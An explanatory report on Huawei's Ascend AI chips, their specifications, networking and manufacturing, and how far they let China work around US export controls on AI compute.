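# China's domestic AI accelerators as a way around US compute controls

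## How AI chips are made and what US export controls restrict

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor for the matrix arithmetic that makes up most of a modern AI model's computation. Developers of the largest models run tens of thousands of accelerators at a time, and the leading supplier is the American company Nvidia. Since October 2022, the United States has used export controls to keep the best of these chips out of China, along with the memory and manufacturing tools that a Chinese chipmaker would need to build equivalents. Chinese firms have continued to develop large models, partly on Chinese-designed accelerators, the most important of which are Huawei's Ascend chips.

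A country can get computing power ("compute") by making chips, importing them, or renting time on chips in a data centre elsewhere. China is short of the tools and memory needed to make chips. Importing them requires a US licence or smuggling. Rented chips remain under foreign control, and a change of law can cut the customer off. The question is whether chips made in China can give Chinese developers the compute that the controls withhold and, if not, how much of the gap imported and rented hardware fills.

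The compute used for a frontier training run has also grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis that argues for keeping the controls. At that rate, a stock of chips just large enough for one year's largest run could complete only about a quarter of the next year's largest run in the same time.

### From design to data centre

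A chip starts as a design. Nvidia and Huawei both lay out their chips' arithmetic units and the links between them, and both write the software that programmers use to run code on the chips (CUDA for Nvidia, CANN for Huawei). Design is probably the step where China depends least on other countries, although American firms lead in chip-design software.

A foundry is a company that manufactures chips for other firms. It projects a circuit pattern onto a disc of silicon (a wafer) with ultraviolet light, etches the pattern, and deposits new material on top. It repeats this for each layer, then cuts the wafer into dies. The logic die does the arithmetic. TSMC, in Taiwan, prints Nvidia's logic dies, while China's leading foundry is SMIC. Foundries label each generation of their process in nanometres, and a smaller number means denser transistors. The densest transistors require extreme ultraviolet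 (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds and which China cannot buy. SMIC therefore uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and has to expose the same layer several times to get fine features. The research institute Epoch AI notes that this lowers throughput and raises cost.

The logic die then needs memory that can supply data fast enough. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a vertical stack of ordinary memory (DRAM) dies that sits beside the logic die and connects to it through thousands of very short wires. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of the world's HBM. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has only recently begun to produce HBM in quantity. Chip designers can use cheaper kinds of memory, but these have lower bandwidth, the rate at which data reaches the logic die.

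Packaging joins logic dies and HBM stacks on an interposer, usually a piece of silicon that carries only dense copper wiring. A foundry can't print a single die larger than about 850 square millimetres, so designers who want a bigger chip put several dies side by side on one interposer. Nvidia's Blackwell, for instance, joins two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM. TSMC packages Nvidia's chips using a process called CoWoS, and specialist assembly and test companies offer similar services. Failures at this stage are expensive because one bad joint can ruin working logic dies and memory.

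Last, a data centre operator mounts the packages in servers and wires them into a cluster. No small group of firms controls this step the way ASML controls EUV machines. Power is not the obstacle either. McGuire rates China equal or superior to the United States in electricity generation, data and research talent, and behind only in computing hardware.

Because these steps run in series, the step with the least capacity limits output. McGuire cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Huawei could make as many as 1.5 million dies in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, because it would not have enough HBM. Huawei's main chip that year used two dies, so 1.5 million dies would have been enough for about 750,000 chips. A government can therefore limit another country's chip supply without controlling every step.

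### The controls of 2022 to 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, released the first of the current rules on 7 October 2022. That rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), applies to both finished chips and the foundries that make them.

The US rule required a licence to export a chip to China only if the chip met two tests. It had to transfer data to other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, and it had to score at least 4,800. The score is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores exactly 4,800, as does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. BIS reviews most licence applications with a presumption of denial. In practice, McGuire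 writes, the rule barred Nvidia's 2020 A100 chip and everything better.

For foundries, the rule put a list of advanced manufacturing tools under licence. Anyone who knows that a product under US jurisdiction will help make chips at an advanced Chinese factory also needs a licence for it, even if it is not on the list. A factory counts as advanced if it makes logic chips at 16/14 nanometres or finer (or with non-planar transistors, which such processes use), DRAM at 18 nanometres or finer, or flash memory with 128 or more layers. Under a separate provision, Americans need a licence to support such a factory, even with goods that are otherwise outside US law. The tool controls took effect on 7 October, the limits on Americans on 12 October and the chip controls on 21 October.

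Most advanced chips are made in Taiwan or South Korea, so a rule covering only exports from the United States would have missed most of them. BIS addressed this with a foreign direct product rule, which extends US jurisdiction to certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or tools. TSMC's factories use such tools, so a Chinese company can't lawfully have TSMC make an advanced AI chip for it and has to turn to foundries inside China.

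The 2022 chip rule restricted only chips that reached its thresholds for both arithmetic speed and transfer rate. A chip with full arithmetic speed and slower links to other chips stayed legal, and Nvidia sold such chips (the A800 and H800) to Chinese customers for about a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced a revision on 17 October 2023. According to its *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, the new rule dropped the transfer rate test, kept the score threshold of 4,800 and added a limit on performance density, which is the score divided by the area of the die. Without a density limit, a designer could split one forbidden chip into several small ones that each pass. Export Compliance Daily gives the main density threshold as 5.92 per square millimetre. A chip with a score of 4,800 would have about that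 density on a die of 811 square millimetres, which is close to the largest a foundry can print. Lower density thresholds apply to somewhat weaker chips.

The same revision, which took effect for chips on 16 November 2023, extended the licence requirement to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate, so a subsidiary in Singapore faces the same restrictions as its parent. It also required licences for more chipmaking tools and gave foundries a list of warning signs that a customer might be hiding a restricted design.

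High-bandwidth memory (HBM) remained unrestricted for another year, until the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The rule took effect on 2 December 2024 and gave exporters until 31 December to comply with its HBM provisions. It covers any memory stack with a bandwidth above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of area, which included every HBM stack then in production. BIS again limited density rather than total bandwidth, this time so that chipmakers couldn't avoid the control by using more, smaller stacks. BIS said it acted because China's own AI chips relied on imported HBM. The rule doesn't count memory already packaged with a processor as HBM, so only the limits on the processor apply.

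The December rule also covers tools made in third countries. BIS had found that Chinese factories kept buying foreign equipment that contained American technology or parts. It now presumes that every chip was made on a production line with at least one American tool. A foreign chipmaking machine that contains a single chip can therefore fall under US law if the buyer is a Chinese firm that BIS has listed for this purpose. Exceptions apply to machines from several countries whose governments can impose their own controls.

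The last rule of this series, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), appeared on 16 January 2025. It imposes wider licence requirements and new checks on foundries and on assembly and test companies. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* attributes the rule to concern that some designers had misstated to the manufacturer how fast their chips were and who would use them. McGuire reports a large case behind this concern, in which TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, in breach of the controls.

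These rules cover making or importing chips, but they don't stop a Chinese company from renting them. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment article, describes such rentals as legal as of May 2026, even when the data centre is in the United States. By then, the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access, but the bill was not yet law. The import rules have loosened in one respect, since the Trump administration announced in December 2025 that it would approve sales of Nvidia's H200 to China.

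How far the controls drive China towards its own chips is disputed. Tan lists faster Chinese self-reliance among the costs of tighter rules. BIS, in the December 2024 text, holds that Chinese leaders have sought an "independent and controllable" chip industry for decades, which would imply that the effort was coming anyway. These positions are compatible, because the ambition is old but a Chinese developer who can't buy Nvidia's best chips has a much stronger reason to accept Huawei's.

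### Training, prefill and decode

How well an Ascend chip works as a substitute depends on whether it is used to train a model or to run one. During training, a cluster repeatedly runs text through the model, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts its billions of numerical parameters (the weights). Thousands of accelerators share this work and constantly exchange results, so arithmetic speed and the network between chips both matter, and a slow network leaves chips idle. Running a finished model for users, called inference, can use far fewer chips at a time and has two stages with quite different hardware requirements.

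In prefill, the model reads the prompt, processing all its words in parallel. The chip uses each weight it fetches from memory for many calculations, so arithmetic speed limits how fast this phase runs. In decode, the model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read the weights again for each token, so memory bandwidth limits the speed.

A rough calculation shows how large this imbalance is. Suppose a model with 100 billion one-byte weights runs on Huawei's Ascend 950DT, which has 4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth and can perform 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Each token takes about two operations per weight, or 200 billion in all.

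- Writing one token takes 25 milliseconds to read 100 gigabytes of weights, and only 0.2 milliseconds of arithmetic.
- Reading a prompt of 2,000 tokens takes the same 25 milliseconds for the weights, and 400 milliseconds of arithmetic.

Operators narrow the gap in decode by answering many users at once, so that each reading of the weights serves all of them. The benefit is limited because the chip must also store and reread a separate record of each conversation (the KV cache). Training also uses decode, because much of the later training of current models teaches them to reason by having them write long answers and scoring the results. A shortage of HBM therefore hurts training as well as service to users.

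### The H100-equivalent

To add up different chips one needs a common unit, and the usual one is the H100-equivalent (H100e), after the Nvidia accelerator that began shipping in 2022. The formula is a ratio of peak speeds:

H100e = dense FP8 speed in TFLOPS ÷ 1,979

or, for a chip that lacks FP8,

H100e = dense FP16 speed in TFLOPS ÷ 989

A TFLOPS is a trillion operations per second, and FP8 and FP16 are 8-bit and 16-bit number formats. "Dense" figures exclude the speedup some chips get from skipping zeros. The Ascend 950DT reaches 1,000 TFLOPS in FP8, compared with 1,979 for the H100, so it counts as about 0.5 H100e. The 2022 US threshold of 300 TFLOPS in FP16 is about 0.3 H100e. Huawei's chip is therefore well above the level at which Nvidia would need a licence to sell a similar chip to China, but it has only about half the performance of the H100, a chip from 2022.

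Published totals don't all use this exact formula. Epoch AI starts from a BIS-style score, speed times bits, which can be higher for chips with very fast 4-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's B300 reaches 13,500 TFLOPS at 4 bits, for a score of 54,000. The H100 scores 15,832, so the B300 counts as 3.4 H100e, but it would rate lower on its FP8 speed alone. Huawei's 950DT gets about 0.5 either way. The method can noticeably change comparisons between Huawei and Nvidia, but not nearly enough to change which company is ahead.

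The larger problem is that the H100e unit measures only peak arithmetic, leaving out memory, networking and software. Leaving out memory can understate the performance of Huawei's chips. The 950DT has about the same memory bandwidth as an H100, so in decode it should come much closer to matching an H100 than 0.5 suggests. Networking determines how much of a cluster's speed is retained when thousands of chips work on one training run. On software, Epoch AI judges Huawei's CANN far less mature than Nvidia's CUDA and expects Ascend chips to deliver less in practice than their H100e figure implies.

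## Huawei's Ascend chips and the systems that link them

Epoch AI estimates that three accelerators make up Huawei's output in 2026. The Ascend 910C went on sale in early 2025, the 950PR followed in the first quarter of 2026, and Huawei scheduled the 950DT for the fourth quarter. The 950PR and 950DT use the same logic dies but different memory.

The Ascend speeds and memory figures below come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*, the Ascend die sizes from Epoch AI, and the Nvidia memory sizes from Nvidia's data sheets. The 910C's speed is calculated from Eric Xu's (2025) Huawei keynote, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, which gives up to 300 PFLOPS for a system of 384 910Cs, or about 0.78 PFLOPS each (a PFLOPS is 1,000 TFLOPS). The last row is the BIS-style score (speed times bits).

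| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia H100 | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sold | early 2025 | early 2026 | late 2026 | 2022 | 2025 |
| Logic dies | 2 of ~665 mm² | 2 of ~400 mm² | 2 of ~400 mm² | 1 of 814 mm² | 2, each near the ~850 mm² limit |
| Memory type | HBM | HiBL 1.0 (probably not true HBM) | HiZQ 2.0 (HBM) | HBM3 | HBM3E |
| Memory capacity | 128 GB | 128 GB | 144 GB | 80 GB | 288 GB |
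| Memory bandwidth | 3.2 TB/s | 1.6 TB/s | 4 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| Peak speed | ~0.78 PFLOPS at 16 bits | 1 PFLOPS at 8 bits, 2 at 4 bits | 1 PFLOPS at 8 bits, 2 at 4 bits | 1.98 PFLOPS at 8 bits | 13.5 PFLOPS at 4 bits |
| Score | ~12,500 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 15,832 | 54,000 |

The 950's score is 36% lower than the 910C's. McGuire pointed out the drop in December 2025 and suggested that Huawei might be struggling to produce advanced chips at home. The die sizes support his suggestion. Total logic area fell by 40% from the 910C to the 950, so the newer chip does about as much arithmetic per square millimetre but has less logic area.

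Epoch AI attributes the smaller die to yield. Defects land more or less evenly across a wafer, so the chance that a die has none falls exponentially with its area. If 70% of 137 mm² phone dies work (an assumption Epoch AI uses for illustration), the working share of dies with area A is 0.7^(A/137), or about 18% at 665 mm² and 35% at 400 mm². The smaller die therefore roughly doubles the working silicon from each wafer. Huawei could use the larger die while many of its 910C dies reportedly came from TSMC, but the 950 depends much more on SMIC, whose process is less mature.

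The score somewhat understates the 950's capabilities, though. The 910C has no hardware for 8-bit floating-point numbers, so a training run that uses them peaks at 1 PFLOPS on a 950 and 0.78 on a 910C. The 950 also exchanges data with other chips 2.5 times as fast as the 910C does. Huawei used some of the 950's reduced die area for SIMT, the execution model behind Nvidia's CUDA, which makes the chip easier to program.

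### Why the 950 comes in two versions

Xu says the two chips are for different workloads. The 950PR is for prefill and recommendation systems, which both need less memory bandwidth, so it uses HiBL 1.0, a cheaper memory that Huawei designed itself. The 950DT is for decode and training, and uses the faster HiZQ 2.0.

Epoch AI accepts this but also points to a supply problem. When the 950PR entered mass production in early 2026, CXMT could not yet produce enough HBM for hundreds of thousands of chips, though it made plenty of LPDDR, a cheaper and slower memory. Xu describes HiBL as a low-cost form of HBM, but a purported photograph of the 950PR shows the memory modules too far from the logic dies for HBM. Epoch AI concludes that HiBL is probably closer to LPDDR, or perhaps a custom design from CXMT. Either way, the 950PR has the same memory capacity as the 910C and half its bandwidth.

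The supply problem probably affects the 950DT too. Huawei's documentation lists a 96 GB version alongside the 144 GB one, with the same bandwidth. Epoch AI expects the chips that ship in 2026 to be the 96 GB version, because CXMT is more likely to be mass-producing stacks of eight memory dies than stacks of twelve.

All the Ascend speeds in the table are Huawei's own peak figures. McGuire reports the one outside result on delivered performance, in which DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100. The ratio on paper is 79%, so the 910C's performance relative to the H100 is about a quarter lower in use. The 60% figure is a single ratio for an older chip, and training and inference could give quite different ones. The 950's new architecture might do better, or it might do worse until programmers have adapted their code to it.

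### The roadmap and the gap to Nvidia

At its annual conference in September 2026, Huawei moved its next chip, the 960DT, forward by three quarters and added the 980 to its plans. Tom's Hardware gives the following specifications. Huawei calls those of the 980 preliminary.

| Chip | Planned release | Date in the 2025 plan | 8-bit speed | 4-bit speed | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
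| 960DT | Q1 2027 | Q4 2027 | 2 PFLOPS | 4 PFLOPS | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s |
| 960PR | Q3 2027 | Q4 2027 | 2 PFLOPS | 8 PFLOPS | 192 GB | 2.4 TB/s |
| 970 | 2028 | Q4 2028 | 3.6 PFLOPS | 14 PFLOPS | 288 GB | 14.4 TB/s |
| 980 | 2029 | none | 7.2 PFLOPS | 28 PFLOPS | 384 GB | 38.4 TB/s |

Most of the improvement over the 2025 plan is in 4-bit arithmetic, which is mainly useful for running finished models. Xu had promised that the 970 would reach 4 PFLOPS at 8 bits and 8 PFLOPS at 4 bits. The new plan lowers the 8-bit figure slightly, to 3.6 PFLOPS, and raises the 4-bit figure to 14 PFLOPS.

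Before this change, Epoch AI put Nvidia's lead per chip at about 7 times in 2026 and 17.5 times in 2027. The first figure compares the B300's 13.5 PFLOPS with the 950's 2. The second matches a comparison between the 35 PFLOPS of Rubin, Nvidia's next generation, and the same 950, which was then due to remain Huawei's best chip for most of 2027. If Huawei keeps to its new dates, the gap should peak at around 17.5 times when Rubin ships in late 2026, then fall to about 9 times within a few months with the 4 PFLOPS 960DT. That would still be wider than the gap between the B300 and the 950.

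McGuire's forecast that the gap would grow from 5 times to 17 times by the second half of 2027 was also based on the 960 arriving in the fourth quarter of that year. He starts from 5 because he compares Nvidia's chips with the 910C, which has the higher score. He expected Huawei to have nothing better than Nvidia's H200 until the 960 arrived, which is now due to happen in early 2027.

Huawei's fairly good recent record on dates is some reason to believe the new ones. The 950PR entered mass production in the quarter Xu had announced. The first cluster of 950DTs started work in mid-November 2026, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026), which relays a South China Morning Post report. But Huawei can meet a release date without producing many chips, and it admitted in September that it cannot make enough for domestic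 demand.

Epoch AI expects SMIC to make the 960 on the same process as the 950, and the 970 on one with transistors only about 20% denser. To double the speed, Huawei therefore also has to use larger dies or put more of them in each package. Either change tends to lower yield.

### Joining more chips

Xu's reply is that Huawei never planned to outperform its rivals' chips individually. He told his audience that the company cannot get advanced manufacturing processes, so it has concentrated on connecting more chips. This argument is stronger than it may sound, because the operator of a large model cares about the arithmetic, memory and bandwidth of the whole system, and about how much of that the network wastes. Where electricity is plentiful, as in China, a developer can make up for a weak chip by buying several.

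Huawei's first large system of this kind is CloudMatrix 384. (Strictly, that is the name of a cloud service; Huawei sells the hardware as the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD.) It joins 384 Ascend 910Cs in 16 racks into one scale-up domain, a group of accelerators on a network fast enough for them to work almost as one machine. Nvidia's equivalent, the NVL72, joins 72 chips in one rack. Multiplying out the chip specifications gives Huawei's system:

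- about 300 H100e, against 245 for an NVL72 with B300 chips;
- 49 terabytes of memory, against 21;
- 1,230 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, against 576.

Together, 384 Chinese-designed chips have about a quarter more peak arithmetic performance than 72 of Nvidia's, and twice the memory bandwidth. Customers are buying the system. Xu counted more than 300 installations in September 2025, and City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026) reports that Huawei counted over 1,000 a year later. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* quotes a research note by the Morgan Stanley analyst Charlie Chan, who also thinks that system design is narrowing the effective gap.

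The next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is much larger. It holds up to 8,192 Ascend 950DTs in 160 cabinets, 32 of which contain only networking equipment, and takes up 1,000 square metres of floor. Xu put its computing power at 8,000 PFLOPS at 8-bit precision and its memory at 1,152 terabytes. He claimed it had 6.7 times the computing power of the Rubin rack that Nvidia planned for late 2026.

That comparison favors Nvidia when measured per chip. The Rubin rack contains 72 packages. (Xu used its older name, NVL144, which counts dies.) The SuperPoD has 114 times as many packages but only 6.7 times the computing power, so on Huawei's own figures one Rubin package has as much computing power as 17 Ascend 950DTs. Seven Rubin racks would match the peak computing power of the SuperPoD's 160 cabinets. The SuperPoD is still by far the larger scale-up domain, which has advantages for some workloads.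 But linking chips this way gives Huawei no advantage in total compute over an Nvidia customer, who could buy a few more racks.

It is also unclear how many large SuperPoDs exist. Huawei claimed in September 2026 that the Atlas 950 was in "large-scale commercial use", but the one it exhibited in July held 1,024 accelerator cards, an eighth of the maximum, according to Tom's Hardware. If the first 950DT cluster only started running in November, the systems in use before then may have been small, or may have held 950PRs, which Huawei also sells in SuperPoD servers. The November cluster cost about $150 million. At Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000 per chip, that would buy at most 7,500 chips, fewer than one full SuperPoD needs.

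### Full-speed and layered networks

Domains with the same number of chips can differ in how well those chips communicate. In an NVL72, each chip can send 900 gigabytes per second and receive as much at the same time, and the switches can carry all 72 streams at once. Any 36 chips can therefore send data to the other 36 at their full combined rate of 32.4 terabytes per second. Engineers call such a network non-blocking. Programmers can put any part of a model on any chip in the rack without worrying about distance. Outside the rack, the speed drops to 100 gigabytes per second per chip, so software has to keep the heavy traffic inside.

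CloudMatrix 384's network is also non-blocking and gives each chip about 400 gigabytes per second of bandwidth. It uses copper cables within a rack and optical fibre between racks.

To keep this property in a larger system, every layer of switches must be able to carry all the traffic that the chips below it can send. For 8,192 chips at 1 terabyte per second each, that means more than 8,000 terabytes per second through the top layer. Epoch AI judges that Huawei can't build this, and the Atlas 950 uses a layered design instead. A rack holds 64 chips, 16 racks form a group of 1,024, and eight groups form the full SuperPoD. What happens to a message depends on where it is going:

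1. A message to a chip in the same rack takes a short, fast link.
2. A message to another rack in the group leaves over links that it shares with traffic from the rest of its rack.
3. A message to another group also crosses the top layer of switches, where it competes with traffic from all 1,024 chips in its own group.

Huawei has not published the ratio between what the links out of each group can carry and what the group's chips can send. If it were one quarter, a single message would still cross at full speed. But with all 1,024 chips sending to other groups at once, each would get 250 gigabytes per second instead of 1,000. In most training runs, all the chips must finish exchanging results before the next step begins, so the slowest route limits the speed of the whole run.

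Huawei's headline figure of 16,000 terabytes per second for the SuperPoD is 8,192 chips times 2 terabytes per second each, counting both directions. It measures how much data the chips can send and receive over the network, but not how much the network can carry from one half of the system to the other, which is the figure needed here.

Layered networks work best when programmers can divide a job so that most traffic stays local. Adding up the results of a training step partly fits this pattern, because each rack can add up its own results first and then send out a single total. Layered networks also suit wide expert parallelism. Many current models are mixtures of experts, which contain a large number of sub-networks and send each token to only a few. Wide expert parallelism spreads these experts over more chips, so each chip stores and reads fewer weights, which helps when the individual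 chip is weak. The messages between experts are many but tiny, so how fast a chip can send and receive them matters more than the bandwidth of its links. Xu claims a delay of 2.1 microseconds between chips in different cabinets, against about 3 for the best existing technology.

A large pool of chips can also share memory. Metro.cz's *Huawei představila novou výpočetní architekturu UnifiedBus pro systémy SuperPoD a clustery* reports Huawei's claim that, when training models with 10 trillion parameters, ordinary DDR memory elsewhere in the system can replace some of the HBM on each accelerator. This would help a company short of HBM, if the network can reach that memory fast enough.

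Google's use of TPUs offers some support for Huawei's approach. Google links 9,216 of its TPU accelerators in one system, where communication speed also depends on where the chips sit. It trains leading models on TPUs, so frontier work doesn't require a non-blocking network. However, Google has had years to fit its software to its network, and TPUs don't have to make up for a manufacturing process as far behind as SMIC's.

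### Clusters of 100,000 chips

Frontier training needs more chips than one SuperPoD holds, so Huawei joins several SuperPoDs into a cluster. Xu announced one with more than 520,000 Ascend 950DTs for the end of 2026. A year later, The Straits Times reported a lower figure, saying Huawei's technology would "soon" allow up to 100,000 chips in a cluster. That would take about twelve full SuperPoDs and, with 950DTs, equal roughly 50,000 H100e, or about 5,900 Rubin chips at 17 Ascends per Rubin.

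How much of this a developer could use depends on model FLOP utilisation (MFU), the share of peak arithmetic that goes into useful training work. MFU tends to fall as a cluster grows because the chips spend more time waiting for one another. Huawei's *Advancing the Agentic World, Building a Solid Silicon Foundation* (2026) puts communication at more than 40% of training time in clusters of ordinary servers. The release also reports a 2.75-fold gain in MFU for a 100,000-chip cluster made of SuperPoDs with about 4,000 chips each.

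That gain comes from a simulation in Huawei's own laboratory, and it doesn't fit well with another Huawei figure from the same conference. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西's *通信墙不破，AI Agent算力不立！华为超节点“黑科技”详解* (2026) reports MFU rising from 20% to 35%, a 1.75-fold increase. The two figures may start from different baselines. Even the lower one would matter a lot, since it would add 75% to the useful output of the same chips. But it is hard to put much weight on either number until someone outside Huawei measures a cluster like this. Epoch AI likewise finds too little evidence from real workloads to conclude that Huawei's networks make up for its weaker chips.

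### What larger systems cost

The cost of using Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's depends on the workload. Epoch AI assumes prices of about $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300. At those prices, matching one B300's peak arithmetic takes almost seven 950DTs and $135,000, excluding networking. Matching its memory bandwidth takes two, which together cost the same as the B300. A Chinese company that mainly runs models for users may therefore pay little extra for Huawei chips, while one that trains models pays much more. The Straits Times reports that Huawei has raised the 950DT's price by 60%, citing tight component supply. If Epoch AI's figure predates the increase, matching the B300's bandwidth with Huawei chips also costs more than buying the B300.

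Using more chips also takes more power, both for the chips and for the switches and optical modules that link them. Xu says copper can connect at most two cabinets, so a system that fills a hall has to convert its signals to light and back. Huawei (2026) claims that a new optical part removes 48,000 optical modules from the 960 SuperPoD. At a typical 15 watts each, those modules would have drawn about 0.7 megawatts. Higher power use makes the Chinese systems more expensive to run, but it probably won't limit how many Huawei can sell.

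Failures may be the worst of the three for training. If each accelerator and its links failed once every five years on average, a full SuperPoD would have a failure about every five hours, while the seven Nvidia racks with the same peak arithmetic would have one about every four days. After a failure, a training run may have to restart from its last saved state unless the system can route around the fault. Xu claims that Huawei has made its optical links 100 times more reliable and that they switch to a spare path within hundreds of nanoseconds, which would deal with broken links but not broken chips.

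SuperPoDs are also difficult to assemble. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had trouble manufacturing even its 72-chip racks, and a SuperPoD has over 100 times as many chips. McGuire calculated that Huawei could build only about 600 SuperPoDs by 2027, even under very generous assumptions about chip production, against almost 300,000 comparable racks from Nvidia.

### LogicFolding

Huawei plans to fit more transistors into the same area by stacking one logic die on top of another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Packing more dies side by side or joining more packages doesn't increase transistor density. With LogicFolding, the transistors stay the same size, but two layers can fit up to twice as many into the same footprint. The layers connect by hybrid bonding, which joins copper pads on the two dies directly. The solder bumps that usually connect the dies in an HBM stack are too large and too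 widely spaced to link two halves of one circuit.

A second benefit of stacking is shorter wires. A chip can run only as fast as its slowest signal path allows, and a short connection to the layer above can replace a long wire across the die.

Data normally enters and leaves a die at its edges. Doubling a die's width quadruples its area but only doubles the length of its edges, so arithmetic capacity grows faster than the connections that feed it. Stacking a second layer of logic worsens this imbalance because it adds arithmetic capacity without, by itself, increasing the supply of data. Huawei proposes stacking memory on the logic as well, so that data can enter across the whole face of the die.

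The first products are Huawei's Kirin smartphone chips. For the 2026 model, Huawei reports 238 million transistors per square millimetre of footprint, up 54% from 155 million, along with 41% lower power use and a 13% higher peak clock speed. Epoch AI points out that the power saving and the speed gain don't occur together. Huawei measured the power saving with the new chip running slower and at a lower voltage than the old one, and the speed gain at full voltage. Huawei folds only the most critical parts, even in this small chip.

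Epoch AI's table of Huawei's plans has no folded Ascend chip before the 990 in 2030. (Huawei credits the 970 and 980 to its "Tau scaling law", but that is a general term for cutting the time chips spend moving and processing data.) Yield is one reason for the wait. If Huawei bonded dies without testing them first, about half of two-die stacks would work for phone dies, at the 70% yield assumed earlier, but only about 1% would work for 800 mm² dies. This is close to a worst case for Ascend. The same formula gives about 12% for 400 mm² dies, like those in the 950, and some bonding machines can pick out dies that have already passed their tests.

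Heat is a harder problem. A phone chip draws perhaps 10 watts and an AI accelerator draws hundreds, and in a stack one layer has to shed its heat through the other. Phones also sell in the tens of millions, so Huawei's suppliers can get a lot of practice stacking phone chips, where mistakes matter less, before they try stacking expensive accelerators.

US controls probably won't prevent the first step, two-layer bonding, because most of the machines for it are outside the controls and the Chinese firm YMTC already uses hybrid bonding for flash memory. For three or more layers, Huawei will need vertical copper connections through a die, and the tools that deposit that copper are controlled.

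Nvidia is likely to stack logic dies in its AI chips before Huawei does. Its Feynman generation, due in 2028, will reportedly do so, and TSMC will make the dies on a 1.6-nanometre-class process that SMIC can't match. Epoch AI estimates that two such layers would hold more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 137 million for Huawei's Ascend 970 of the same year. Huawei's density target for 2031, on a phone chip, is 400 million. Nvidia may also join up to 1,152 Feynman chips in one scale-up domain, which would reduce Huawei's advantage in system size. By 2030, when Huawei plans its first folded Ascend, Nvidia could be shipping Feynman's successor.

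## Logic dies: the TSMC stockpile and SMIC's production without EUV

Huawei has had two sources of logic dies for its Ascend chips, TSMC and SMIC. TSMC made a large batch in 2023 and 2024, and Huawei has probably used most or all of it. SMIC makes the rest on DUV machines, and Huawei will depend on SMIC for nearly all its dies once the TSMC stock is gone.

### The dies from TSMC

TSMC could not lawfully make AI dies for Huawei, so Huawei ordered them through an intermediary. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) put the total at more than 2.9 million dies. The older Ascend 910B uses one of these dies and the 910C uses two, so the batch was enough for at most about 1.45 million 910Cs.

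Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and forecast 805,000 for 2025, of which 653,000 would be 910Cs. They think output would have been much lower without the TSMC dies. Epoch AI cites a teardown of a 910C that found TSMC logic dies and Korean memory, but SMIC also made Ascend dies in the same period, and a teardown can't show how many it made.

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's stock of TSMC dies to run out by about June 2026. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use it up during 2026. A rough count gives a similar date. The Ascend chips of 2024 and 2025 needed about 2 million dies. If all of those came from TSMC, about 900,000 were left at the start of 2026, and the 430,000 further 910Cs that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would need 860,000. Any dies that SMIC supplied would raise the number left, while packaging failures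 would lower it. The stock can't be used for the Ascend 950, which has a different die.

The sale broke US export controls, and the US responded in part with a January 2025 rule that imposed new checks on foundries and packaging companies. Patel and colleagues consider the checks too weak. They believe TSMC was still making Huawei's data-centre processors and the switch chips for CloudMatrix 384 in 2025. If they are right, SMIC has had more wafers free for Ascends than it otherwise would have.

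### Printing fine lines with DUV

The wavelength of a lithography machine's light limits how close together it can print lines. SMIC's best machines use light of 193 nanometres and hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image (immersion lithography). In one exposure, they can print repeating lines about 80 nanometres apart. A 7 nm-class chip needs some of its lines about 40 nanometres apart or less. (The "7 nm" is a label and doesn't match any one dimension on the chip.) EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so an EUV machine can print such lines in a single exposure.

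SMIC gets to the same spacing by multipatterning, which means building up one layer from several rounds of printing and etching. The simplest version prints every second line first and then prints the others in the gaps. Another version uses the printed lines only as a scaffold:

1. The DUV machine prints lines at twice the spacing that the design needs.
2. A deposition tool coats the wafer with a thin film, which also covers both sides of every line.
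3. An etching tool strips the film from the flat surfaces, and a further etch removes the original lines. Two thin walls remain where each line stood.
4. The walls serve as a stencil for etching the layer below, which now gets twice as many lines as the machine printed.
5. One or more further exposures cut the lines to the right lengths.

Repeating steps 2 and 3 on the walls doubles the number of lines again. A factory can therefore pack lines much more densely than its machines can print directly, but each pass adds to the cost.

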